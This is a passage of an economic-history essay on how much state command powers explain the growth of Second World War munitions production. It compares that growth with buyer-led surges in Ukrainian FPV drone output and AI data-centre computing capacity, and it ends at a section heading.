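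Permission to use a patent also does not provide much of the knowledge a manufacturer needs. At Linden, General Motors had a licence for the Wildcat and help from Grumman, including sample parts and aircraft to take apart. But at the end of 1942 it still had no reliable parts list for the plane, and its workers were improvising tools and selecting parts that happened to fit together. A cooperative designer could save a licensee months of this work, but a court could not easily compel such help.

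### What a rich buyer could copy

Using an empty factory is the easiest of these measures for a private buyer to copy. Packard fitted out a disused plant in Detroit for its Rolls-Royce engines, and in September 1942 General Motors took over much of a closed gin distillery next to the Linden plant. Both firms had government contracts, but they did not need to force anyone out.

Elon Musk's company xAI did something similar in 2024, when it turned a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre. By the company's account, the site was running 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. Starting with an existing building saved time, and xAI did not need a seizure order to get it. But xAI was installing finished computers made by other firms. A weapons factory would also need production machinery, trained operators and a supply of parts, and arranging these took most of the time at Linden.

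A rich buyer could also purchase a working manufacturer and replace its managers, as Britain did at Short Brothers, but the owner can refuse to sell at any price. The buyer could then try another firm, unless only one makes what the buyer needs. Regulators might also block the sale, particularly if the company makes weapons.

Licences are similar. Many designers will sell one, and the buyer can hire engineers who already know the product. If a designer refuses, a private manufacturer that uses the patent anyway risks a court order to stop, a risk that a government contractor doesn't face. This risk would do little to deter people secretly planning to overthrow the government, because anyone can read a patent and the owner would first have to discover that they were using it. Lacking the unpublished knowledge of how to make the product reliably would be a greater obstacle.

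A company cannot order a competitor to close a production line, however much money it has. It can only buy the materials the competitor would have used, which is expensive when supplies are tight. Suppose steel mills make 100 tons a month and their existing customers take 95. A new buyer who needs 30 tons must bid up the price until those customers give up 25 tons, and pay the higher price for all 30. The government could free the same 25 tons without raising the price by forbidding some customers to use steel. A buyer who needed only five tons could take the mills' spare output without displacing anyone.

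## How much of the wartime growth the powers explain

A government can free up steel by forbidding some customers to use it, an advantage no private buyer has. Weapons output might still have grown almost as fast without that advantage, because factories were also receiving enormous orders, hiring unemployed people and getting better at making unfamiliar products. Economists and historians have argued ever since about how much each factor contributed.

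### Command economy or gold rush

The historian William McNeill saw the wartime economies as a return to command after a thousand years of states relying, to varying degrees, on markets. He thought the American government had in effect scheduled the whole country as if it were one large factory. The economist Lionel Robbins thought private firms could not have responded quickly or single-mindedly enough on their own.

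Landon-Lane and Rockoff tentatively describe the wartime surge as the "gold rush of 1942". After the discovery of gold in California in 1848, people left their farms because the government paid a fixed price for gold that was well above the cost of finding it. In 1942 the government offered attractive terms for munitions and for the factories to make them, and firms and workers rushed in. By then, corporate profits after tax had risen by about 40 percent since 1939. Alcoa, which critics had accused of expanding too slowly, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 once the Defense Plant Corporation offered it good profits at little risk. A town of 800 people in southern Indiana grew to 15,000 as labourers came to build a DuPont powder plant.

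On this reading, output rose slowly at first because factories take time to build. An aircraft assembly plant took an average of 31 months from authorisation to full production, so one authorised in the autumn of 1940 would have reached full production in the spring of 1943. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* judges that the work of providing the necessary capacity was virtually complete before the country had been at war for a year. Much of the increase in 1943 was therefore already on its way, regardless of the system officials introduced that year for distributing metal.

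The evidence from profits is less clear than the 40 percent figure suggests. Ilzetzki (2023) notes in *Learning by Necessity*, a study of American aircraft plants, that most aircraft makers had lower profit margins during the war than before or after it. This is compatible with the 40 percent figure, because a firm that earns 4 percent on sales of $100 million makes twice as much as one that earns 10 percent on $20 million. But manufacturers were responding more to the volume of guaranteed business than to generous prices.

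The comparison also fits some industries badly. A gold prospector could start with a pan and did not have to give up a thriving business. Carmakers had to give one up to make weapons, and in 1941 they kept making cars until the government stopped them all at once. A much higher price for weapons might have persuaded them to switch earlier, but nobody tested this.

### Growth before most of the controls

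The War Production Board's annual totals, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce, do not show the slow growth under weak controls that should have occurred if compulsion caused the surge. The last two columns are calculated from these totals. The totals are higher than the Harrison figures quoted earlier because the two series count and value munitions differently.

| Year | Munitions output, billion dollars at 1943 costs | Annual production multiplier | Increase, billion dollars |
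|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | – | – |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 3.7 | 23.1 |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 1.8 | 24.8 |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 |

Output tripled in 1941, though the United States was at peace until December. It grew fastest in 1942, when the priority ratings were in disarray, and more slowly in percentage terms in 1943, when the Controlled Materials Plan took effect.

But the growth of 1941 started from a low level. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, points out that only 1 in 12 of the more than 300,000 aircraft built between 1940 and the end of the war was complete by Pearl Harbor. Barely 5 percent of the period's defence spending had taken place by then. Early output was so small that it barely disturbed civilians, so the growth of 1941 is poor evidence of what the country could have done without controls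 at 1943 levels of output.

Field also writes that in December 1941 there was little or no rationing of consumers or producers, apart from machine tools. This is slightly too strong, since officials were already allocating copper and had made carmakers reduce output. But the controls were far weaker than they became in 1942.

The effect of the powers is easier to isolate in the aircraft industry, because its expansion began before Congress gave the president authority over priorities in June 1940. Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, and about 6,000 combat aircraft in April and May 1940. Britain took over the French orders when France fell, and by the end of September its planned purchases exceeded 14,000 planes, under contracts worth about $1.5 billion.

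In response, manufacturers expanded the floor space of airframe, engine and propeller plants from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 13.1 million a year later and 25.5 million at the start of 1941. Floor space grew 1.4-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second, although the second year includes six months of the enlarged American programme. Pratt & Whitney quadrupled its engine capacity between May 1938 and May 1940. Private capital paid for most of the early expansion, because firms expected foreign and American orders to continue.

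Britain and France still needed Washington's permission to buy. American law banned arms sales to countries at war until November 1939, and the Air Corps withheld its newest models from foreign buyers until March 1940. It then agreed to wait longer for its own aircraft, partly because it wanted the extra factories that foreign orders would pay for.

### Idle workers and idle machines

Early growth was also easier because much factory capacity and labor was idle. Most American aircraft plants ran little more than one shift a day in 1938 and made fewer than 4,000 planes, military and civilian. Planners thought the same plants could make 15,000 military aircraft a year, although the official history considers this too optimistic. Unemployment fell from 10.9 percent in May 1940 to 1.5 percent by August 1945, according to Rockoff's *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of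 U.S. Mobilization* (2025).

Landon-Lane and Rockoff ran the regression described earlier on growth in total munitions and in each category of weapon, such as ships or guns. Higher unemployment predicted faster growth in every case, and the Controlled Materials Plan had no statistically significant effect in any. Its estimated effect was positive for every category except aircraft.

The unemployment result is suggestive, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Unemployment fell through most of the period. Percentage growth slowed over the same months, partly because an equal monthly increase is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Any other measure that declined steadily from January 1942 might therefore have predicted growth about as well.

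Estimates also differ on how much slack remained. Gropman's figure of five million unemployed at the end of 1941 would be about 9 percent of the labour force, but Ilzetzki cites a study by Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn that found no excess capacity left by 1941. Some of the difference depends on whether people on government work relief count as unemployed. Either way, idle workers cannot explain most of the increase in 1943, when employers almost everywhere were short of staff.

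Plants also used their machinery for longer. Ilzetzki measured this from aircraft makers' monthly reports, taking the hours people worked as a share of the hours they would have worked if every plant had run a full shift around the clock. The median plant's share rose from a normal peacetime level of about 35 percent, or roughly 60 hours a week, to 52 percent, or 87 hours, at the end of 1942, then fell through the rest of the war. Longer hours thus contributed to growth in 1942, but aircraft output continued to rise in 1943 as weekly hours fell.

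### Practice and the Liberty ships

Workers and managers also became faster as they repeated the same job. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, in which the labour needed for the nth unit is

H(n) = H(1) × n^(−b),

where H(1) is the labour needed for the first unit and b measures how quickly the producer improves. Each doubling of the total number built multiplies the hours by 2^(−b).

The classic example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 of them. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) gives these figures for the four largest yards.

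| Yard | First ship, thousand labour hours | Last ship | Record | First ship, days | Last ship, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735 | 475 | 406 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 1,164 | 352 | 302 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 1,199 | 465 | 412 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 530 | 294 | 253 | 25 |

Calship built 336 of these ships. Comparing its first and last ships gives b = ln(1,735/475) / ln 336, or about 0.22, so each doubling of the number built reduced the hours per ship by around 14 percent. This is within the 12 to 24 percent range that the economist Allan Searle found in 1945 for individual yards.

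A falling curve does not show that practice caused the fall. Thompson examined Calship's records and found that the yard had also acquired much more equipment. The first two investment authorisations, which paid for 14 building berths and their supporting facilities, made up only a third of the eventual total. Later money bought larger cranes and automatic welding machines, which let workers assemble big sections of a ship indoors or on flat ground before lifting them into place. Calship had also started its first ships while still building the yard, and low productivity on the first dozen or so may account for half of the total improvement.

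Some of the gain came from lower quality. Workers on incentive pay welded quickly and sometimes badly, and more than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures. More productive yards launched more ships that cracked. Once Thompson had allowed for equipment, quality and how fully the yard used its capacity, practice explained almost none of the gain.

That conclusion may be too strong, because yards often learned what equipment to buy by building ships. Admiral Howard Vickery of the Maritime Commission travelled from yard to yard, telling each what the others did better, and some of the new investment followed his suggestions. Thompson replies that yards made their major purchases promptly after unexpected increases in ship orders, which suggests that larger orders prompted the purchases more than experience did.

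*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) combines monthly labour records for ships, aircraft and vehicles with the costs of more than 500 military products. It attributes roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time, though products varied a great deal. War production is unusually useful for separating the two effects because output rose and then fell. In most industries output rises steadily, so the effect of experience is hard to distinguish from the effect of time passing. Ford's output of one armoured car, for example, peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car continued to fall.

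Even if practice deserves most of the credit for faster shipbuilding, yards also hired many more workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945) shows that employment rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to 556,000 when the United States entered the war, and to 1.72 million in December 1943. During 1944 employment fell by about 16 percent, but yards delivered roughly 30 percent more tonnage of new naval vessels than in 1943, and slightly more merchant ships. The Bureau credited this mainly to the experience yards gained by building the same or similar ships repeatedly.

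None of these improvements required command power. A yard needed long runs of one design and someone to pay for the cranes. Draft deferments contributed to the tenfold rise in employment, but employers achieved most of it by offering wages.

### Plants under pressure

Learning curves are also hard to interpret because officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver. A plant's efficiency might therefore have been the reason it built many aircraft, rather than the result. Ilzetzki found clear signs of this in the aircraft plants that accumulated the most output, which had been more productive to begin with.

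To get around this problem, Ilzetzki looked for changes in orders that were unrelated to the plants receiving them. Generals decided how many bombers, fighters or transport planes they needed largely based on events at the front. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers over Schweinfurt, beyond the range of their escorts, and the belief that bombers needed fighter protection became entrenched. A fighter factory might then receive more orders even if it had not improved.

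Ilzetzki used data on 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, which he grouped into six broad types. He predicted each production line's monthly output from the number of aircraft of the same type that all the other plants made that month. He compared lines within the same month, after allowing for permanent differences between them and for their recent output.

A 1 percent increase in demand raised output per hour worked by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that used their machinery or workers most intensively at the start. These plants had the most reason to change their methods because they could not simply add a shift. They were more likely to adopt assembly lines, subcontracted more work, and were better at limiting absenteeism.

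If the estimate held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would raise output per hour by about 26 percent, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. Even with this gain from the pressure of extra orders, the plant would need 59 percent more hours of labour, and therefore many more workers, to fill them.

The totals are consistent with this. After January 1942, labour and floor space in the aircraft industry both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of planes produced grew 3.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70 percent of the increase came from more labour and space and 30 percent from using them better. If output is measured by weight, which allows for the shift to heavy bombers, the productivity gain is much larger and explains at least half of the growth.

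Ilzetzki's result is the best evidence that demand itself made factories more productive. But it cannot measure the effect of the Controlled Materials Plan or wage controls, because these affected every plant in the same month and the comparison removes anything all plants had in common. The plants that responded well to new orders might have done worse if the government had not secured their aluminium.

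### German aircraft contracts

Germany seems at first to offer strong evidence that command powers raised output. Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, and by July 1944 his ministry's index of weapons output had more than tripled. Admirers credited his reforms, which reduced the number of designs, made firms share their methods and replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices.

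Scherner and Streb (2016) recalculated the series in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* and found no break in 1942. Speer's statisticians had used January and February 1942, when output was low, as their baseline. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) report in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* that the index also included weapons from occupied countries and aircraft that firms had only repaired.

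Budraß and colleagues studied annual audits of seven companies that represented about half of Germany's aircraft producers. The air ministry had introduced fixed prices for series production in 1937 and chosen a few types for long production runs in 1938. Output per worker, measured by value added, then grew by 59 percent in the four years before Speer, with gains of 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940 and 6 percent in 1941. Under Speer it grew by only 7 percent over the next two years, with gains of 3.5 percent in 1942 and 3.7 percent in 1943.

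A Junkers Ju 88, a twin-engined bomber, took 100,000 hours of labour to build in October 1939. By August 1941 the average at three firms was 15,317, and Junkers needed about 7,000 at the end of its 1942–43 accounting year. Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year, so individual workers had little time to become expert. Budraß and colleagues think managers did most of the learning, by introducing assembly lines and interchangeable parts.

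Fixed prices gave managers a reason to cut costs. Suppose the ministry agreed to pay 100,000 marks for an aircraft that it expected to cost 95,000. If the firm reduced the cost to 90,000, its profit doubled to 10,000 marks. Under a contract that paid cost plus 5 percent, the same saving would have reduced its profit from 4,750 marks to 4,500. The ministry at first allowed profits of up to 10 percent of sales, then inspected the firm's books and set a lower price for later batches. This weakened the incentive, since firms could expect to lose part of any large saving. Junkers may have delayed some improvements until after a price cut.

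It is hard to say how much the contracts contributed, because a new bomber becomes easier to build under any contract. Most American aircraft makers worked for cost plus a fixed fee and still improved a great deal. *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* (Streb) gives some evidence from synthetic rubber that fixed prices helped. The German chemical company I.G. Farben, which sold at fixed prices, improved its efficiency more than American producers on cost-plus contracts did. A later article, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010), also stresses subcontracting, which historians had largely neglected.

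German aircraft output grew after 1941 mainly because the firms had more plant and labour, and much of that labour was coerced. At Heinkel's factory in Oranienburg, the share of concentration camp prisoners among manual workers rose from 11 percent in September 1942 to 53 percent in March 1944. Command therefore mattered more for the size of the German workforce than for its efficiency. A private buyer could offer a fixed price and negotiate the right to inspect a firm's books, but it could not supply the workers.

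Official orders could also waste production. In mid-1943 the air ministry told Henschel, another Ju 88 manufacturer, to prepare to make a Messerschmitt heavy fighter instead. When the changeover was almost complete, the ministry withdrew the instruction and Henschel had to return to the Ju 88.

### Did mobilisation make industry less productive?

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, disputes the view that American industry as a whole became more efficient. He estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945. That left it about a tenth lower in 1944 than in 1941, and almost a fifth lower in 1945. From 1929 to 1941 it had risen by about 3 percent a year.

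This can be true even if every factory was improving. Suppose a tractor plant produces goods worth 100 dollars for each hour of labour. When it converts to tanks, that figure falls to 60 dollars, then rises to 75. Someone who studies only the tank line will see productivity rise by a quarter, even though the plant is still less productive than it was before the war. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that in the first half of 1943 war industries were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939.

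Field uses the heavy bomber as an example. The B-24 and the larger B-29 both became cheaper as factories built more of them, but a B-29 cost about three times as much on average. Switching to the B-29 therefore lowered productivity if each one was worth less than about three B-24s in combat, and weapons had no ordinary market price to show whether it was. Munitions made up about 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944, so estimates for the war years depend heavily on assumptions about their value. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because factories mostly made civilian goods in both years, and it gives a smaller productivity decline of 1.4 percent a year. The economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical.

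If Field is right, production grew because the country put far more labour, machinery and material into it, even though shortages, hoarding and stoppages wasted some of them. This makes the power to redirect resources look more important than it does from the learning curves alone. But money also redirected resources. Rockoff concludes from Field's work that America converted its economy through hard work and a great deal of spending, not by a miracle.

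### Price controls and the size of the purse

Some controls were necessary mainly because of other controls. *Guns and Ice Cream* describes rationing as the flipside of price controls. Civilians consumed perhaps 5 percent more in 1944 than in 1940, but their total wages and salaries were 170 percent higher. If they had spent the same share of their pay in both years, prices would have had to rise to about 2.6 times their 1940 level to match spending to the goods available. Taxes and saving absorbed part of the difference, but at controlled prices people still wanted to buy more than the shops had, so the government had to ration goods.

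Metals were similar. When officials held prices down, manufacturers could not get more copper by offering to pay more, so they hoarded it, searched for it or bribed suppliers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that officials expected much of the Controlled Materials Plan's benefit to come from relieving these problems. The government could have let prices rise, but it would have paid far more for its weapons and angered people whose wages did not keep up. Rationing therefore did more to limit and spread the cost of the surge than to start it.

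A small buyer would not face this choice, because its orders would hardly affect prices. A very large buyer would, and it could not freeze prices. It would also need enough money. The gold rush of 1942 depended on a government that spent tens of billions of dollars a year on weapons and could sell some of its bonds to the central bank. Bossie and Mason argue that someone also had to bear the risk of building factories for unfamiliar products.

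The command powers thus explain little of the growth before 1942, and probably only a modest part of the efficiency gains afterwards. They are most likely to have mattered from 1942, when the United States was spending close to half its national income on the war while keeping inflation under control. Nobody has measured how much smaller the peak would have been without the powers. The table's ratings of the strength of evidence are judgements based on the studies above and the earlier evidence about materials, labour and plants.

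| Cause of growth | Strength of the evidence | Does it require holding the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Large, dependable orders and money for factories | Strong; aircraft capacity grew quickly under foreign orders from 1939 | Not to place the orders, but in practice yes to pay for a whole war economy |
| Completion of plants begun earlier | Strong for the timing of aircraft output | No |
| Unemployed workers and underused plants | Strong until about the end of 1941, weak for 1943 | No, but the slack has to exist |
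| Practice, long runs and better equipment | Strong that labour per unit fell; disputed how much was practice | No |
| Pressure of demand on busy plants | Strong for American aircraft, untested elsewhere | No |
| Fixed-price contracts | Moderate, mainly from German aircraft and rubber | No |
| Keeping metal and plants from civilian producers | Plausible from 1942, but unmeasured | Yes |
| The Controlled Materials Plan | Weak for total output; possible for particular weapons | Yes |
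| Compulsory labour | Weak for the United States; strong for German output late in the war | Yes, on that scale |

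## Ukrainian drones and AI data centres as surges led by buyers

We can't observe how much smaller output would have been in 1943 without state controls, but two recent surges come closer to showing how production grows without them. Ukrainian workshops have gone from making almost no FPV drones to millions a year. Technology companies have filled data centres with AI chips at a rate that rivals wartime aircraft production. In both cases, manufacturers expanded mainly because buyers offered to purchase their products, and officials seldom had to order them to expand.

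The main buyer of Ukraine's drones soon became the state, which had taxes and foreign aid to spend, so the drones are evidence about whether a surge requires compelling producers. The data centres are better evidence about whether private money is enough to produce one.

### From home workshops to millions of drones

Euromaidan Press (2024) traces the FPV attack drone to July 2022, when Ukrainians fitted a munition to a small drone and flew it through the doors of a hut with Russian soldiers inside. Ukrainian firms made only 3,000 to 5,000 drones of all kinds that year. The country imported about 530,000, nearly all from China, according to Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a study of the industry's supply chains.

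Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2023 differ widely. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine now set to produce 4 million drones annually* gives 300,000, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives 800,000. Many of the makers were volunteers assembling drones at home, which may explain why nobody has a firm count.

Later figures are more consistent. Army Recognition's *Ukraine emerges as world leader in drone technology* reports that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, of which more than 1.5 million were FPVs. According to Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, the defence minister said the armed forces received 3 million FPVs in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as the year before.

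| Year | Drones of all types | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 made | very few |
| 2023 | 300,000 or 800,000 made | no reliable figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million made | over 1.5 million made, about 1.2 million delivered |
| 2025 | at least 4 million made | 3 million delivered |
| 2026 | 10 million a year, as of July | 8–9 million made (estimate) |

The estimate for 2026 comes from Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (November 2026). It leaves out bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. Firsov is not an official source, but other evidence supports his estimate. In January the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put the industry's capacity at more than 8 million FPVs a year. In July President Zelensky said that Ukraine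 was making 10 million drones of all types a year and aimed for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the defence ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline is wrong because the figure covers deliveries, not production, and a 3.7-fold total is a rise of 270 percent, not 370. The agency supplied 2.4 million FPVs in 2025. If its FPV deliveries grew 3.7-fold across all of 2026, they would reach 8.9 million, close to Firsov's estimate.

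FPV deliveries thus grew about 2.5-fold in 2025. Growth in 2026 was probably between twofold and threefold, depending on whether production in 2025 was 3 million or, as a drone manufacturer quoted below says, 4 million. By comparison, American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. The Ukrainian rates are far above the 1.32-fold growth that Denain and Rivière give for FPV drones worldwide, which supports the suspicion that their figure covers the whole drone market.

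An FPV drone is much simpler than a fighter, so multiplying output by the same factor is a smaller industrial achievement. But by 2025 the drone industry was no longer growing from a base of a few thousand units, and it was still growing faster than is normal in peacetime.

### Who paid for the drones

Ukraine's army had little money for drones in 2022, so donors paid first. Volunteer networks raised the funds from the public, according to OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a study by a Warsaw research institute. Workshops formed to supply particular units, which told them directly what worked. The resulting variety became a nuisance, as Ukraine's drone forces ended up operating more than 250 models.

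In 2023 cities and brigades became important drone buyers. A city could return 10 to 100 percent of the income tax it collected to military units registered there, and the units bought drones with it. The Snake Island Institute put this and other municipal buying at hundreds of billions of hryvnias. Most of that cannot have gone to drone makers, since OSW puts the whole industry's 2023 revenue at just over 44 billion. The government ended the arrangement around the end of 2023 and moved the tax to the central budget.

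The central government had started more cautiously. Ukrinform's *Gov't eases rules for importing UAV components* reported 16 state contracts with Ukrainian manufacturers and a plan to spend about 20 billion hryvnias in 2023. In 2024 the state ordered 1.6 million drones for 114 billion hryvnias, an average of about 71,000 hryvnias ($1,800) per drone.

Orders have since grown much larger. The procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (between $7 billion and $8 billion) in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Some of the money comes from the European Union, which paid out 1.2 billion euros for drones and missiles in October 2026 and still had 15.4 billion euros of defence support available for the rest of the year.

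Private investors contributed very little by comparison. Defence start-ups attracted nearly $5 million in 2023, and a government innovation programme gave out $2.3 million in grants. The industry could start with so little capital because a workshop could assemble a drone from bought parts and sell it within weeks. Drone makers largely avoided the financing problem that stopped American engine makers in 1940, since they didn't have to build a $10 million plant before selling the first unit.

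By 2025 manufacturers could make more drones than the government could afford. UNN's *The Rada approved tax and customs benefits for drone manufacturers* reports that the ministry responsible for defence industry said firms could produce up to 10 million drones that year if the state ordered them. Output was less than half of that. Officials may have overstated the industry's capacity, but output rose steeply when orders increased in 2026, as one would expect if money had been the main limit.

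### What the state did besides buying

The Ukrainian government made drones more profitable to produce. Until March 2023 a manufacturer could earn up to 30 percent profit on its own goods and services but only 1 percent on foreign components. On a drone with 16,000 hryvnias of imported parts and 4,000 of Ukrainian work, the permitted profit was 1,360 hryvnias. The government then raised the limit to 25 percent, which would allow 5,000 hryvnias on the same drone if the rate applied to the full cost. The minister in charge, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers launches mass UAV production in Ukraine* (2023) that the old rule had encouraged firms to move abroad or manipulate documents. The industry lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022 and earned over 13.8 billion in 2024.

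RBC-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy approves tax incentives* reports that in June 2023 Zelensky approved laws removing value-added tax and import duty on drone components. The relief did not cover many of the materials used to make components. A firm paid tax on magnets it imported to make motors in Ukraine, but not on finished motors it imported from China. The laws therefore helped assembly grow quickly but discouraged firms from making their own parts.

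Later measures dealt with financial risk. The government let manufacturers include the cost of loans in their prices, as announced in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone and EW equipment manufacturers are now allowed by the government*. It also began adjusting contract prices for drones controlled through an optical fibre, because component costs had become so volatile that a supplier with a fixed price might have lost money on every drone. By April 2026 the forces had already received more than 92 percent as many of these drones as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

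Two of the government's contributions did rest on command power. One was draft exemption. Komersant Ukrainian's *All hands on deck* (2025) reported that from September 2025 defence firms could protect all their draft-liable employees, up from half. In December the government introduced what the industry's association considers a fixed quota. The association complained in *NAUDI warns of critical risks for defence industry* that firms could no longer quickly exempt new specialists when they expanded. As in wartime America, the exemptions mainly protected employers from a labour shortage that conscription had helped to cause.

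The government also restricted exports, so manufacturers could not freely sell to foreign customers who might have paid more. In October 2025, 51 percent of drone makers were considering moving production abroad, and 61 percent of those gave the export restrictions as a reason, according to OSW's *Exports under special supervision* (2026). The restrictions kept drones available for the Ukrainian army, but they probably reduced investment, because factories could not freely use idle capacity to fill foreign orders.

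### Chinese parts and Chinese controls

One reason Ukraine did not need a system for rationing metal is that Chinese factories already made most of the parts for its drones. Consumer drones, phones and toys use similar motors, batteries and cameras in enormous quantities. Denain and Rivière put world camera production at 7 billion a year. Ten million drones with one camera each would use 0.14 percent of that, whereas American aircraft makers in 1943 needed much of the country's aluminium.

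This also made the industry vulnerable to a government it could not influence. The Chinese drone maker DJI stopped selling to both Ukraine and Russia in April 2022. From 2023, the Chinese government introduced several rounds of export controls. It required licences for engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment in September 2023, and in September 2024 it extended the controls to a wide range of parts, including motors, frames and flight controllers.

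When DJI refused to sell, Ukrainian buyers turned to resellers, and the price of a popular model rose only slightly, from about $2,600 to $2,900. Some components were much harder to replace, and by February 2024 the price of certain flight controllers had tripled. In a 2025 survey of 30 manufacturers by Snake Island Institute and an industry council, 12 reported delays in deliveries from China.

Ukrainian output still roughly doubled each year under these controls. Firms bought through intermediaries in countries such as Poland and Vietnam. The head of the drone maker Vyriy said this took longer but added only 1 to 2 percent to the price. Firms also made more parts themselves. Vyriy relied on China for nearly 90 percent of its components three years ago and now gets 70 to 80 percent from Ukraine, according to ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026).

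China's direct share of imported drone parts fell from nearly 90 percent at the start of 2024 to 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026. The real decline was smaller, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech probably came from China. An executive at TAF, another large manufacturer, estimated that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60 percent and cut production by a similar amount. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes how hard it is to build* (2026) reported that Ukraine had obtained an exemption from European Union rules to buy Chinese components.

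On 18 November 2026 China began requiring export licences for more engines, radio modules, speed controllers and motors. Some of these engines go into the attack drones that Russia assembles at Alabuga, and Ukraine welcomed the change, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). It is too early to know how strictly China will enforce the new rules.

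The controls have been leaky because China has not tried to cut off every customer. In 2025 OSW thought that a ban aimed only at Ukraine would have little effect and that a ban on exports to everyone was unlikely. The experience is therefore reassuring about partial restrictions, but it is little evidence of what a determined embargo would do.

Russian buyers secured parts more directly, by buying Chinese production capacity. TAF's founder was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month, enough for 25,000 four-motor drones, when Russians bought the factory. Another Russian buyer purchased a Chinese firm's production lines to move them to Russia. These purchases gave the buyers first claim on the output, as a wartime priority rating would have, without requiring authority over the Chinese owners.

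Drone makers now also compete with AI companies for optical fibre, and commercial customers have been outbidding both Ukraine and Russia. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, said in Latent Space's *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones* that data centres use the same fibre as drones, and that Chinese factories had told Ukrainian and Russian buyers the fibre was sold out.

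### Growth in AI computing

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year.

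The annual rate of 2.5 for AI measures computing power, while the 2.8 for wartime fighters counts aircraft, so the two are not directly comparable. If a factory makes 100 chips one year and 160 the next, and each new chip is 1.56 times as powerful, computing power grows 2.5-fold while the number of chips grows 1.6-fold.

Those are roughly the proportions in an earlier Epoch AI study of leading AI supercomputers, which Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* summarises. The supercomputers' performance grew 2.5-fold a year and their number of chips 1.6-fold, a rate at which the number of chips doubles in almost 18 months, compared with 8 months for fighters. The split for all AI chips sold since 2024 may be different, but newer chips have replaced older ones quickly. By January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the older H100 less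 than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Fighters also improved during the war, so a measure of their combat value would have grown more than 2.8-fold. AI chip production therefore probably grew more slowly than fighter production on either measure. The number of chips produced grew at a rate closer to the 1.7-fold for American and European artillery shells, which is still extremely fast for an industry of this size.

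Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and at the start of 2026 they planned to spend around $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compared their consumption to that of New York State. It also projected that the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they could keep increasing their spending only by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares.

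### How companies buy priority

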